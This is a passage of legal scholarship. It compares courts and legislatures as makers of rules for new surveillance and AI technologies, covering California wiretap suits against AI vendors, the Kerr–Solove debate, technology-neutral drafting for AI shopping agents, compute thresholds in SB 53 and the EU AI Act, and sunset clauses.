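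The Legislature amended CIPA's pen register provision but left section 631 unchanged. SB 690, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, ends private lawsuits under the pen register provision over websites and apps, and applies retroactively, reaching back two years (WilmerHale, *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026)). A 2025 attempt to amend both provisions had stalled (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (2026)). Newsom asked legislators to revisit the rest of CIPA, but Pan and colleagues expect plaintiffs to turn their pen register claims into wiretap claims in the meantime.

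### Where the rulings stood in late 2026

The rulings had not converged on a general rule. In May, Holland & Knight (2026) found no bright-line rules on generative AI and privacy, and noted that courts had decided for both sides. In August, Epstein Becker Green wrote that courts were still split over when the two tests apply.

Trial judges have agreed on some results. In *Ambriz*, *Taylor*, *Invoca* and *Otter.AI*, they all allowed wiretap claims to continue against companies whose AI handles live conversations. In the Otter case, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed a claim of unauthorized computer access but kept those about real-time interception and eavesdropping by a third party (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). But none of the judges decided in these orders that a company had broken the law. Courts are also considering similar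 claims against ChatGPT and Grok (Dinzeo, *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, 2026).

Courts applying federal law can reach the opposite result. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a patient's claim that RingCentral's AI had eavesdropped on calls to her dentist, because the federal Wiretap Act exempts interception in the ordinary course of a communications company's business.

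Some cases end before a court applies either test. The *Thele* plaintiffs sued Google for turning on Gemini features that could read their private messages. The judge dismissed the case because federal courts require a concrete injury, and the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed or explained how they were harmed. Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that *Popa v. Microsoft*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling on website tracking, puts *Ambriz* in doubt for a similar reason. A vendor that could have misused a call but did not may have harmed nobody.

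Plaintiffs have adapted to these rulings faster than judges have reconciled them. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a new suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. The plaintiff quotes SoundHound's privacy policy to show that the company uses conversations for its own purposes, much as Taylor did with ConverseNow's. She also sued in state court under state law only, probably because state courts can be less strict about injury.

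Another suit concerns Granola, a notetaker that captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers, so nobody else in the meeting sees a bot. People who do not know that software is recording them are unlikely to sue, and this case exists partly because Granola allegedly advertised its invisibility. The plaintiff also makes a federal claim. Federal law normally allows recording with one participant's consent, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or tort, and the plaintiff argues that violating California's CIPA falls under that exception. Federal claims may therefore also depend on the unsettled meaning of the California statute.

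Businesses can act before there is a final answer. Weil suggests that AI vendors consider giving up the ability to use callers' conversations for their own purposes, which should make them safer under either test. Most companies could adopt this as a working rule, though no court has required it. The main burden would fall on vendors that need the data to improve their AI, and the law may turn out to allow what they gave up.

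Dickinson could reasonably object that CIPA is an unfair test, since a statute about wires and messages in transit is the kind of law the article warns against. This objection would explain the trouble over Meta's 0.2 seconds, but not the disagreement over third parties, which has little to do with wires. In the third-party disputes, judges are asking whether a company that supplies a machine for someone else's conversation takes part in that conversation, and they would face much the same question under any general law against eavesdropping.

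It is also close to the question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where one published opinion gave the region's federal trial courts a rule within nine months. Nearly four years of trial rulings since *Javier* have not produced such a rule for AI on the telephone. The third premise is therefore strongest where disputes end before an appeal, and more lawsuits will not help unless some reach a court whose decision binds the others.

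## Whether legislatures make better rules than courts

Judge Bybee thought that legislators, not judges, should update California's wiretap law. Scholars of surveillance law have argued since 2004 about whether this division of labor is sensible. The fourth premise of the argument against adjudication is that some other rule-maker would do better than courts. The scholars' debate is a good test of that premise because courts and Congress have both made rules for many of the same technologies.

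### Kerr's case for Congress

Kerr (2004), in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies*, argued against the "popular view" that courts should respond first when a new technology threatens privacy, with legislatures "a distant second". His example was *Kyllo*, whose rule reached far beyond the thermal imager in the case. Kerr wanted judges to be cautious while a technology is changing quickly and to let legislatures write the main rules. This argument is about who should make the rules, unlike his later argument for waiting, which is about when a court should rule.

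Kerr argued that legislatures are preferable to courts because they write more comprehensive and balanced rules, update them sooner, and understand the technology better. Solove (2005) disputed all three claims in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference*.

The two agreed that Congress had already set many of the rules. By 2005, federal statutes limited police access to stored email, bank records, credit reports, cable subscriptions and video rentals, while the third-party doctrine left much of this information without Fourth Amendment protection. Justice Alito expressed a view similar to Kerr's in the Supreme Court case *Riley*, writing that legislatures "are in a better position than we are" to respond to technological change (quoted in Izant, 2016).

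### Are statutes more complete?

A judge can settle only the questions a case raises, but a legislature can write rules for a whole field. Kerr praised Congress for creating eight legal standards for electronic surveillance. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, for example, police needed a warrant for email stored for up to 180 days, but only a subpoena or court order for older messages.

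Solove replied that most of these standards were weak. A Fourth Amendment warrant requires probable cause, meaning trustworthy information that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. To use a pen register, the government only had to certify that the information it sought was relevant to an investigation, and the judge then had to grant the order.

Most of the statutes also lacked an exclusionary rule, so prosecutors could use evidence that police had obtained by violating them. Defendants therefore had little reason to challenge violations, and Kerr himself had criticized this omission. The omission also gives judges fewer chances to explain what a statute means, which may be one reason Kerr could describe electronic surveillance law as "famously complex, if not entirely impenetrable". That description seems hard to reconcile with his claim that legislatures write clearer rules.

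Solove also found large gaps in the statutes. The foreign intelligence statute covered silent video surveillance, but the one on ordinary criminal investigations did not, so a foreign spy had more statutory protection from hidden cameras than an American citizen. The rules for medical records depended on who held them, so records held by a doctor were protected but those held by a health website were not.

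Kerr answered that Solove was comparing real statutes with an idealized Fourth Amendment. The objection is fair because the Supreme Court had left many of the same gaps. Solove's evidence shows that Congress often wrote incomplete rules, but not that judges would have written complete ones.

### Who updates the law sooner?

Legislatures can act at any time, whereas Kerr estimated that courts' Fourth Amendment rules trail statutes and technology by at least a decade. But Solove counted only five major changes to federal electronic surveillance law by 2005, in 1934, 1968, 1978, 1986 and 2001. For domestic surveillance, which leaves out the 1978 change, the gaps were 34, 18 and 15 years.

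The table, based mainly on Solove's history, shows what Congress did after seven Supreme Court rulings that left something unprotected or undecided.

| Ruling | What the Court left unprotected or undecided | Response from Congress | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmstead*, 1928 | Telephone calls tapped from outside | Communications Act, 1934 | 6 years |
| *United States v. United States District Court*, 1972 | Surveillance of foreign powers | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | 6 years |
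| *Miller*, 1976 | Bank records | Right to Financial Privacy Act, 1978 | 2 years |
| *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, 1978 | Newsrooms, which police could search with an ordinary warrant | Privacy Protection Act, 1980 | 2 years |
| *Smith*, 1979 | Dialed telephone numbers | Pen Register Act, 1986 | 7 years |
| *Knotts*, 1983 | Tracking a car on public roads | None by 2005 | |
| *Dow Chemical*, 1986 | Magnified aerial photographs | None by 2005 | |

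When Congress responded to a ruling, it did so within seven years. That figure isn't comparable to the Court's usual lag of nine to fourteen years, which starts at the first use of a technique. Measured from first use, Congress took at least 21 years to regulate pen registers, and the Court took at least 14 to rule on them.

Solove's best example of inaction by Congress is *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*. The Environmental Protection Agency had photographed a chemical plant from the air with a powerful mapping camera, and the Court held that this was not a search. It reasoned that enhancing human vision "somewhat" raised no constitutional problem, but did not say how much enhancement would. Congress could have answered that question for every kind of sensor but passed nothing, and the first national rule on thermal imaging of homes came from the Court 15 years later, in *Kyllo*. Kerr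 may be right that *Kyllo* is a poor rule, but if the judges had waited for Congress, there would still have been no rule when Solove wrote.

Email is the best example for Kerr's side. Congress protected it in 1986, before most Americans had used it, while the Supreme Court had still not ruled on stored email in 2005. But by acting early, Congress had to guess how people would use email, and its guesses became outdated. By 2013, Kerr wanted Congress to repeal the 1986 law and start again, according to the Library of Congress (2013). He reported that everyone at a congressional hearing seemed to agree the law needed revising, but that there was "a long way to go" before any bill passed.

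Solove's explanation is that Congress usually needs a dramatic event before it acts, whereas a court has to deal with an issue whenever a case raises it. Congress made the 2001 changes, for instance, in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed less than two months after the September 11 attacks. Sherry (2002), writing about legal problems raised by computers, thought Congress was particularly likely to make mistakes when fast-changing technology creates a perceived crisis. If both are right, Congress tends to act quickly when it is especially likely to get the details wrong.

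Sometimes neither legislatures nor courts act. In 2016 police were using cell-site simulators, which locate phones by imitating a phone tower, and no federal statute or Supreme Court ruling covered them. Izant found that police agencies were setting their own rules, which varied from place to place.

### What judges understand

Kerr's third reason is that judges work with poor information. They see a short factual record, narrow legal briefs and a brief oral argument. This is enough for a traffic stop, which any judge can picture. But in cases about encryption or wireless networks, judges may lean on "the crutch of questionable metaphors" and have no way of knowing whether the facts before them are typical.

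Kerr repeated this passage in *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution* (2010), a blog post written the day after the Supreme Court heard *City of Ontario v. Quon*. The city of Ontario, California, had given pagers to some police officers, and Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding the monthly text limit. His superiors obtained transcripts of his messages from the wireless company to find out whether the limit was too low. Many were personal and some were sexually explicit. Quon argued that reading them was an unreasonable search. At the hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts asked what the difference was between a pager and email.

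All nine justices agreed that the city had acted reasonably. They assumed, without deciding, that Quon could expect his messages to be private, and the majority warned against saying too much about an emerging technology "before its role in society has become clear". Kerr had recommended very similar caution. Justice Scalia refused to join that part of the opinion and called changing times "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty". Because the Court left the question open, public employers and their staff still did not know whether messages on work devices were private.

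The lower courts had already decided a different question in the case under a statute, the Stored Communications Act. The Ninth Circuit held that the wireless company broke the Act by giving the city the transcripts, and the Supreme Court left that ruling alone. But the trial judge had read the same Act in the company's favor. The Act treats two types of provider differently, and the judges disagreed about which type a paging company was. Solove had made the general point that courts have to interpret statutes too, so giving the subject to Congress does not spare judges from understanding the technology.

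Kerr's example of a mistaken ruling is *United States v. Bach*. A trial judge had ruled that a police officer must be physically present when an internet provider searches its servers under a warrant. Kerr filed a brief explaining how providers comply with warrants, and in 2002 the Eighth Circuit reversed the ruling. Solove calls this a success story because the appeals court got the right information and corrected the error. Kerr thinks the rule would have slowed investigations without protecting anyone's privacy, or else required police to be stationed permanently at internet providers. The case fits both accounts, but the correction depended on an expert volunteering a brief, which courts can't count on.

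Neither *Quon* nor *Bach* shows that legislators would understand technology any better than judges, and Solove doubted that the average legislator does. Judges also learn about technology. Eight of the justices who decided *Quon* took part in *Riley* four years later, and by then they plainly understood what people keep on their phones.

### Who should go first?

Colb (2004), in *A World Without Privacy*, tested Kerr's advice with an imaginary "brain wave recorder" that detects, from ten feet away, whether someone is sad, pregnant, sexually aroused or feeling guilty. Police could point it at a man whose neighbors find him strange, and they would not need to touch him or his property. If courts leave such a device to Congress and Congress does nothing, the police may use it on anyone.

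Kerr, in *Technology, privacy, and the courts*, replied that he had never said the Fourth Amendment has no role in cases about new technology. He had described judges as relying on property law without recommending that they should. Colb also doubted that Congress has the constitutional power to protect privacy adequately. Kerr has the better answer here, because Congress's power over interstate commerce reaches communications networks and almost any device that has crossed a state line. But he leaves Colb's main problem unsolved, because he does not say how long a judge should remain cautious while Congress does nothing.

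Swire (2004), in *Katz is Dead. Long Live Katz*, worried that the contents of telephone calls could lose the protection *Katz* had given them even if no judge overruled the case. He expected companies to routinely record many calls as telephone service moved to the internet, and the Supreme Court had given the government broad access to stored records.

Swire wanted the Court to announce basic principles and Congress to supply the details. Solove agreed, citing *Berger* and the federal wiretap statute that followed it. He imagined a law that allowed thermal imaging scans with a court order instead of a full warrant. Under his approach, judges would ask whether the law limited the scope of searches, aimed them at particular suspects and put the police under real supervision, and would not strike it down merely for departing from *Kyllo*.

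Kerr later argued, in *The Effect of Legislation on Fourth Amendment Protection* (2017), that statutes should not influence how judges read the Constitution. One of his reasons was that every fight over a privacy bill would otherwise become a proxy fight over the Fourth Amendment, giving people who wanted weak constitutional protection a new reason to oppose strong statutes. Kahn-Fogel's *The Benefits of Using Investigative Legislation to Interpret the Fourth Amendment* defends letting statutes have that influence. Solove's proposal is less vulnerable to Kerr's objection than most, because it draws its principles from the Fourth Amendment and only requires the statute to satisfy them.

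### Kerr's 2025 book and Chatrie

In *The Digital Fourth Amendment* (2025), Kerr asks judges to start from the nearest physical equivalent of a digital search and apply the old rule, unless technology has changed the balance of power so much that the rule needs adjusting. He wants judges to be bold in some areas, requiring probable cause before border agents search an American citizen's phone and barring the government from using evidence of unrelated crimes found on a hard drive. He remains cautious about records held by companies, and considers *Carpenter* wrong and premature.

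Tokson (2026) objects in *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a *Michigan Law Review* book review, that this method can justify almost any result, because a judge may either apply the old rule or adjust it and Kerr gives little guidance on which to do. Tokson also thinks the method protects too little. Kerr argues in the book, for example, that police need no warrant for geofence data because users gave an app permission to record their location. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Chatrie* in June 2026.

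Tokson's own research offers some support for courts. Lower courts applying *Carpenter* between 2018 and 2021 focused on how revealing the data was, how much of it the police obtained and whether the person had handed it over voluntarily. So within about three years, judges had begun to draw a general test from a deliberately narrow ruling without help from Congress.

Other evidence in the review favors legislatures, although Tokson does not use it that way. Government agencies buy location data from brokers, and Kerr's book treats this as a minor concern because few court cases involve it. Tokson replies that agencies work hard to keep the purchases out of court documents, and that some brokers forbid them to mention the data in legal proceedings. A congressional committee can investigate such a practice without waiting for a lawsuit, while judges cannot rule on it if they don't know about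 it.

The reactions to *Chatrie* also show what courts leave undecided. Techdirt's *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) saw little to celebrate, and *How Justices Stayed Off The Geofence In Location Data Case*, a Law360 article by lawyers, said the justices had avoided the more complicated questions. Someone still has to decide how large an area a warrant may cover and when police may learn a user's name. Congress settled such details for wiretaps in 1968, and judges might need a dozen cases to do the same for geofences.

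Kerr's claim about detail therefore holds up better than his claims about speed and understanding. Legislatures can write procedures, time limits and graded standards that a judge deciding one case cannot. Solove's evidence shows that they often don't, and are slow to revise what they have written. It does not show that courts make better rules overall, and Solove explicitly declined to say that they do. The fourth premise is too simple if it means that any legislature will do better than any court.

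### Disputes with no constitutional minimum

In a surveillance case, judges can apply the Fourth Amendment even if Congress has never considered the technology. Private disputes have no such constitutional minimum, so if Congress does nothing, judges rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, contracts and tort law. If none of those covers a harm, the person harmed has no claim.

In disputes over AI agents, telling judges to be cautious also doesn't tell them which side should win. In a search case, a judge who hesitates to call a new technique a search lets the police keep using it until Congress acts. But with AI agents, a judge who hesitates to extend the CFAA lets the AI company keep using its agent, while one who hesitates to limit *Power Ventures* lets the website's owner keep the agent out. Either way, a private company wins in the meantime.

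Kerr's point about detail applies well to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit could decide only whether Perplexity had probably broken existing law, while Congress could require every shopping agent to identify itself, say when a website may refuse one, and treat cloud-based agents and Comet alike. Solove's warning also applies, because a statute that protected users only from agents of a certain design would have the same kind of gap as medical privacy rules that cover a doctor but not a health website.

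Judges have less trouble getting information in these cases. Amazon and Perplexity can both afford engineers and expert witnesses, so a court will probably learn how Comet works, but probably not whether Comet is typical. Schauer's worry that one vivid dispute distorts a judge's rule applies here too, because it does not depend on the Constitution. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, found Schauer's account of those biases very persuasive but suggested that his overall verdict on the common law might be too harsh.

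Congress may respond faster to rulings in private disputes than it did to surveillance rulings. Copyright has a long record of such disputes. *Happy Birthday Statute of Anne* (2010) describes how courts decide how copyright applies to a new technology, and Congress then decides whether and how to respond. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that companies could sell piano rolls without paying the composers, and Congress gave composers a right to payment the next year. When the Court held in 1968 that cable systems could retransmit broadcasts without paying, Congress took eight years to change the rule. Both corrections came sooner than the 39 years it took to overturn *Olmstead*.

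Composers and broadcasters had organizations and money, as Amazon and the large AI companies do, but shoppers whose agents slightly overcharge them have neither. Congress is therefore more likely to correct a ruling that hurts an industry than to address a small harm to millions of users. Courts would seldom hear cases about such harms either.

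## Technology-neutral drafting

If Congress wrote a law on AI assistants built into web browsers, the law would cover Comet but miss a shopping agent that runs in the cloud. A technology-neutral law, which describes conduct or effects without naming a particular technology, could cover both. Supporters of this approach hope it would also cover agents that nobody has built yet.

A law can be neutral in three respects, and many laws manage only one or two:

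- It is neutral about means if it covers an act however someone does it. A ban on entering another person's computer applies to a burglar at the keyboard and to a hacker abroad.
- It is neutral about effects if it treats two technologies alike whenever they do the same thing to the people affected. A law that protects a telephone call on a cable but not the same call on a satellite link fails this test.
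- It is neutral about actors if it applies whoever acts, whether that is a police officer, a company or a piece of software.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is technology-neutral. It defines a computer so broadly that in 2005 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, thought it covered every cell phone and iPod. Nobody in *Amazon v. Perplexity* had to argue about whether Amazon's servers were computers. The difficulty was the word "whoever", because the drafters had assumed that a person would do the accessing.

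### How specific wording ages

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires American intelligence agencies to get an order from a special court for what it calls electronic surveillance. The definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 1801. Definitions* sets different conditions for wire and radio. Suppose an agency wants to listen to a man in Karachi who is phoning Chicago. If the call arrives by cable and the agency taps the cable in the United States, that is electronic surveillance, because one end of the call is in the country. If the call arrives by satellite, the definition applies only when both ends are in the country, so the agency can listen without an order.

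By the mid-2000s most overseas calls traveled through fiber-optic cables, and intelligence officials complained that the law now protected foreign terrorists. The internet added to the problem because, as *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains, foreign targets were using American networks without entering the country. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which depends on who and where the target is, regardless of how the message travels. Congress left the wire and radio definitions in place for other surveillance, and they were still in the Code in January 2026.

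The 1978 wording may not have been a mistake, though. Officials told Congress that almost all overseas calls had gone by satellite in 1978. David Kris, who later headed the Justice Department's national security division, replied that cables had also carried many. If Kris was right, Congress may have meant to protect calls on cables in 1978, and may have removed that safeguard in 2008 thinking it was correcting a mistake.

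Section 702 is neutral about cables and satellites, but its requirement for rules on searching collected messages may be aging. The student note describes AI tools that process messages as they arrive, before an analyst has typed a search. The note proposes judging such automated steps mainly by "human observability".

A law can also become outdated without naming any technology. The Stored Communications Act's rule that police need no warrant for email stored for more than 180 days mentions no device or product, but it depended on email working as it did in 1986. As Kerr explains in *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* (2014), storage was expensive, and a message waited on a central computer until the recipient dialed in and downloaded it. If a message was still there after six months, the recipient had probably abandoned it. Then storage became cheap, people kept years of mail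 on their providers' servers, and the rule gave most of it the weaker protection. Calo's reply to Kerr, *Communications Privacy for and by Whom?* (2014), allows that Congress may have understood "a snapshot of the technology" but says Congress missed where the technology was heading.

A court acted before Congress did. Investigators had told Steven Warshak's internet provider, NuVox, to save copies of his future emails without his knowledge. In 2005 they used a subpoena and then a court order to collect 27,740 of them, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *U.S. v. Warshak* (2010). On December 14, 2010, the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over a customer's email, and that the 1986 Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed this without one. It was the first federal appeals court to decide whether a warrant is required,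 according to Welty's *Big News about Law Enforcement Access to Email*.

The correction was incomplete. The ruling bound courts in only four states, though Arnold & Porter expected its influence to spread (*Sixth Circuit Requires Warrants for Production* (2011)). Because the investigators had relied on the Act, the court did not overturn Warshak's conviction on this ground (JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules valid search warrant required for e-mail search* (2010)). The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* still contained the 180-day wording in 2026.

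Title III, the 1968 wiretap law, has a different kind of gap. In the early 1980s the FBI hid microphones and cameras in Chicago apartments where members of the FALN, a violent Puerto Rican separatist group, were building bombs. The agents wanted cameras because they expected the members to work in silence and to play the radio loudly when they talked. In *United States v. Torres*, Posner (1984) wrote for the Seventh Circuit that Title III did not cover the cameras, because it regulated the "aural acquisition" of communications and a man silently making a bomb is not communicating. He supposed that Congress had ignored television cameras in 1968 because they were too bulky and noisy to hide.

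In 1986 Congress made Title III much more technology-neutral by extending it to almost any transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence" (U.S. Code). A Ninth Circuit panel later applied the amended law to silent video, but the full court disagreed in 1992. Although the new wording was neutral about how people communicate, the law still protected only communications.

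Judges have filled part of this gap by requiring warrants that meet the main standards of Title III, but they cannot supply the rest of the statute. Thompson, in *Accountability for Domestic Silent Video Surveillance and Future Technologies* (2025), points out that someone whom police film unlawfully cannot claim damages under Title III, and that the officers do not face the discipline it prescribes.

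The table also includes the Pen Register Act, which at first covered only devices that record "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. The table counts from the year of enactment, so it overstates how long each law was out of date.

| Law | Wording | What changed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title III, 1968 | "Aural acquisition" | Cameras became small and quiet | None by Congress; courts filled part of the gap from 1984 |
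| FISA, 1978 | Wire and radio | Calls moved to fiber-optic cables | By Congress after 30 years |
| Stored Communications Act, 1986 | 180 days | Storage became cheap | By a court after 24 years, in four states |
| Pen Register Act, 1986 | "Numbers dialed" | People moved to the internet | By Congress after 15 years |

### Ohm's case against neutrality

These examples seem to favor neutral laws, but the law professor Paul Ohm, who knew most of this history, defended technology-specific surveillance statutes. In 2010 he set out the three best arguments for neutrality and answered each.

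Supporters of neutrality want the same rule to apply whether a terrorist's call travels by cable or satellite, since the route is a matter of chance. Ohm accepted this where two technologies really are alike. But some people treated neutrality as a principle in its own right, and one scholar had used it to argue that border agents should be able to search a laptop as freely as a pad of paper. Ohm thought that comparing the laptop with the pad should settle the question, and that the principle added nothing. Four years later, in *Riley*, the Supreme Court similarly compared phones with wallets and gave phones their own rule.

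Supporters also say that technology changes too fast for Congress, so a law that names a technology soon covers too little. Ohm's central reply is that neutral laws avoid this problem by covering too much. They extend automatically to each new technology, including ones that no witness or committee considered, and so come to apply beyond the evidence that persuaded legislators to pass them. His chief example was CALEA, a 1994 law on making telephone networks easy to wiretap, which regulators later extended to internet services. A newer example is California's pen register provision, which plaintiffs' lawyers have used against ordinary websites.

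The remaining argument for technology-neutral laws is that legislators who do not understand technology should write in general terms and leave the details to people who do. Ohm replied that a general surveillance law leaves the details to the executive branch, which does the spying and has repeatedly abused its powers. A law limited to one technology forces the executive to return to Congress when it wants to use another.

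That reply is weaker for private disputes over AI agents. When Congress leaves a word such as "access" vague, judges decide what it means, and they have no stake in whether Amazon or Perplexity wins. But this can take a long time. The CFAA has referred to exceeding authorized access since 1986, and the Supreme Court didn't settle what that meant until *Van Buren*, 35 years later. A neutral law can therefore cover a new technique from the first day, yet take courts decades to clarify.

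Ohm wanted Congress to name technologies, but in terms one or two steps more general than the device that worried legislators. After an outcry over Carnivore, an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic, Congress passed a reporting rule that referred to the tool by its later name, DCS-1000. Ohm thought this name far too narrow, "software" far too broad, and "packet-capture device" about right. When people stop using the named technology, the law stops mattering and Congress has to consider the subject again. Ohm preferred this to a fixed expiry date because the reconsideration comes when the facts have changed.

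Ohm's main evidence was the Pen Register Act. Its phrase "numbers dialed" covered mobile phones as well as landlines without an amendment. The phrase did not fit the internet, so Congress had to reconsider it in 2001 and replaced it with wording that covers addressing information on any network. Ohm thought the timing was close to ideal. But according to Kerr, law enforcement had been applying the old wording to the internet all along, so the law had not visibly lapsed. Congress also made the change in the rush after the September 11 attacks, which was a poor time to reconsider the law carefully.

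If a law is allowed to lapse, people also need other protections. For surveillance, Ohm relied on the Fourth Amendment, whose vagueness makes government lawyers hesitate, and on telephone and internet companies, which fear lawsuits from their customers. If a law on AI agents lapsed, people would have roughly the rules they have now.

Ohm's method is hard to apply to Comet. The most specific description is the product's name, and one or two steps more general is "browser-based shopping agent". A statute that used this phrase would already fail to cover Perplexity's later agents, and Congress might have to revisit it every six months, which Ohm wanted to avoid. The term "AI agent" would last longer, but legislators would have to settle the borderline cases.

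Ohm did accept neutral rules from judges. A judge who misunderstands a technology directly affects only the parties, and later cases can expose the mistake, whereas a bad statute applies to everyone at once and takes a majority to repeal. This is a good argument for case-by-case adjudication, although correcting a mistake can take decades, as it did with *Olmstead*.

### Compute, capability and conduct

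Lawmakers have already had to decide how to describe AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, use three kinds of test between them.

Some laws use a compute threshold, which depends on how much calculation went into training a model. As enacted, California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and puts its heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the EU threshold but below California's.

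A compute threshold is fairly easy to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used. But the threshold is a proxy for ability, and like the 180 days, it is an imperfect one. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability each year. If a model takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one could take 1.5 × 10^25 in three years, and SB 53 would not cover it. Both laws allow the threshold to be updated. The European Commission can change the EU figure itself. In California, a state department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but they need the legislature's approval.

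The EU AI Act's compute threshold is a proxy for capability. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Act's test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises automatically as the field advances. Read literally, however, this test could release a model from regulation just because another developer has built a better one.

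Legislators could instead set an ability threshold, but then someone has to measure ability. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was too uncertain to determine with confidence whether a law covering models with time horizons above 24 hours would have applied to it.

A conduct rule applies based on what the software did. SB 53 contains one within its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This wording is neutral about actors because a court can make the comparison without deciding whether software can commit a crime. SB 53 limits the rule to models over the compute threshold and to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

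Neither kind of threshold would help decide *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon would have the same complaint about an unwanted visit whether the agent's model took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train, and the company that supplies an agent may not have trained its model. Thresholds can identify models that deserve close supervision, but a dispute about who may enter a website needs a rule about conduct.

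### One neutral sentence and three tests

A technology-neutral rule might read: "No one may cause software to act on another person's computer or account without that person's permission." It doesn't mention browsers, servers or AI, and it applies regardless of what harm results. Because it covers whoever caused the software to act, it also avoids the question of whether the software is itself an actor.

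Applied to a shopping agent, the sentence requires both the shopper and the agent's provider to have Amazon's permission, wherever the agent runs, because both cause the software to act on Amazon's computers. It therefore reaches further than the Ninth Circuit's ruling and gives Amazon the victory that the court denied it. Some legislators might vote for it without noticing this. If the sentence instead ended "without permission from that person or from an account holder", Perplexity would win. Both versions are equally technology-neutral, so neutrality gives no reason to choose between them.

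A screen reader is a program that reads web pages aloud for blind people and lets them press buttons and fill in forms from the keyboard. It acts on Amazon's website in much the same sense as Comet's assistant. Under the first version, Amazon could forbid unfamiliar web browsers and, unless disability law prevented it, screen readers. This is the overreach Ohm warned about. Legislators who had heard only about shopping agents would have regulated screen readers without consulting the people who use them.

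Drafters could exempt software that carries out one command at a time. But a screen reader that fills in a whole form on request would lose the exemption, and lawyers would again have to argue about what counts as an agent. The second version protects blind customers who have accounts, but not those who are only browsing.

In the last test, a user asks an agent to find the cheapest lamp, and it enlists 5,000 other agents from dozens of companies. Each agent opens a few pages on the same shop's website. Under the first version, everyone in the chain has arguably caused the visits, so the user could be liable for software they had never heard of. Adding "knowingly" would protect the user, but it might leave nobody responsible, since each company knows only what its own agents did.

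The second version has the opposite problem. If the user has an account with the shop, the user's permission may cover every visit, even if the visits together bring the website down, because the sentence applies to each act separately and the harm comes from the number of acts.

A legislature could add a limit on traffic and a rule about how far responsibility passes from one agent to the next. Both would need details about how swarms work, which may change as quickly as the agents do. If the legislature adds neither, judges will have to decide who caused what in each case.

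## Sunset clauses

A legislature that has to guess how swarms of AI agents will work can limit the harm from a wrong guess by adding a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Sunset clauses differ from other clauses that set dates. A review clause requires someone to study the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force whatever the study finds. A sunrise clause delays a law's start, for example until an agency has enough staff to enforce it. A moratorium blocks regulation for a fixed period. If legislators do nothing, regulation can resume when a moratorium expires, whereas a sunset clause ends the regulation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to one.

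Most statutes stay in force until a majority repeals them, so an outdated law can survive for decades. A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless its supporters win a majority to renew it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) write in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a rule then "must earn renewal with evidence". The date also makes legislators revisit a subject they might otherwise ignore. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) calls one such date Congress's "self-imposed forcing function".

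If a sunset clause works, it answers Solove's complaint that Congress usually waits for a dramatic event before acting, and it limits the time needed to correct a bad law to the length of the law's term. It does not widen what the law covers, and it shortens the delay before a law is passed only if opponents let the bill through sooner because it is temporary.

### The PATRIOT Act provisions

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Sections 206 and 215 stayed temporary. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a target from phone to phone. Section 215 let the government ask a secret court to order a business to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. Congress later set the 2004 "lone wolf" provision, which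 covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group or government, to expire on the same schedule.

Congress extended the expiry dates at least six times between 2005 and 2011 (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*), sometimes for only weeks. The government never used the lone wolf provision in those years, so Congress can't have based its renewals on evidence that it worked.

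The deadlines also did not bring to light the most important fact about Section 215, which was that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been using it since 2006 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress extended the section four times between December 2009 and May 2011, but the public learned of the program only in 2013, through documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden.

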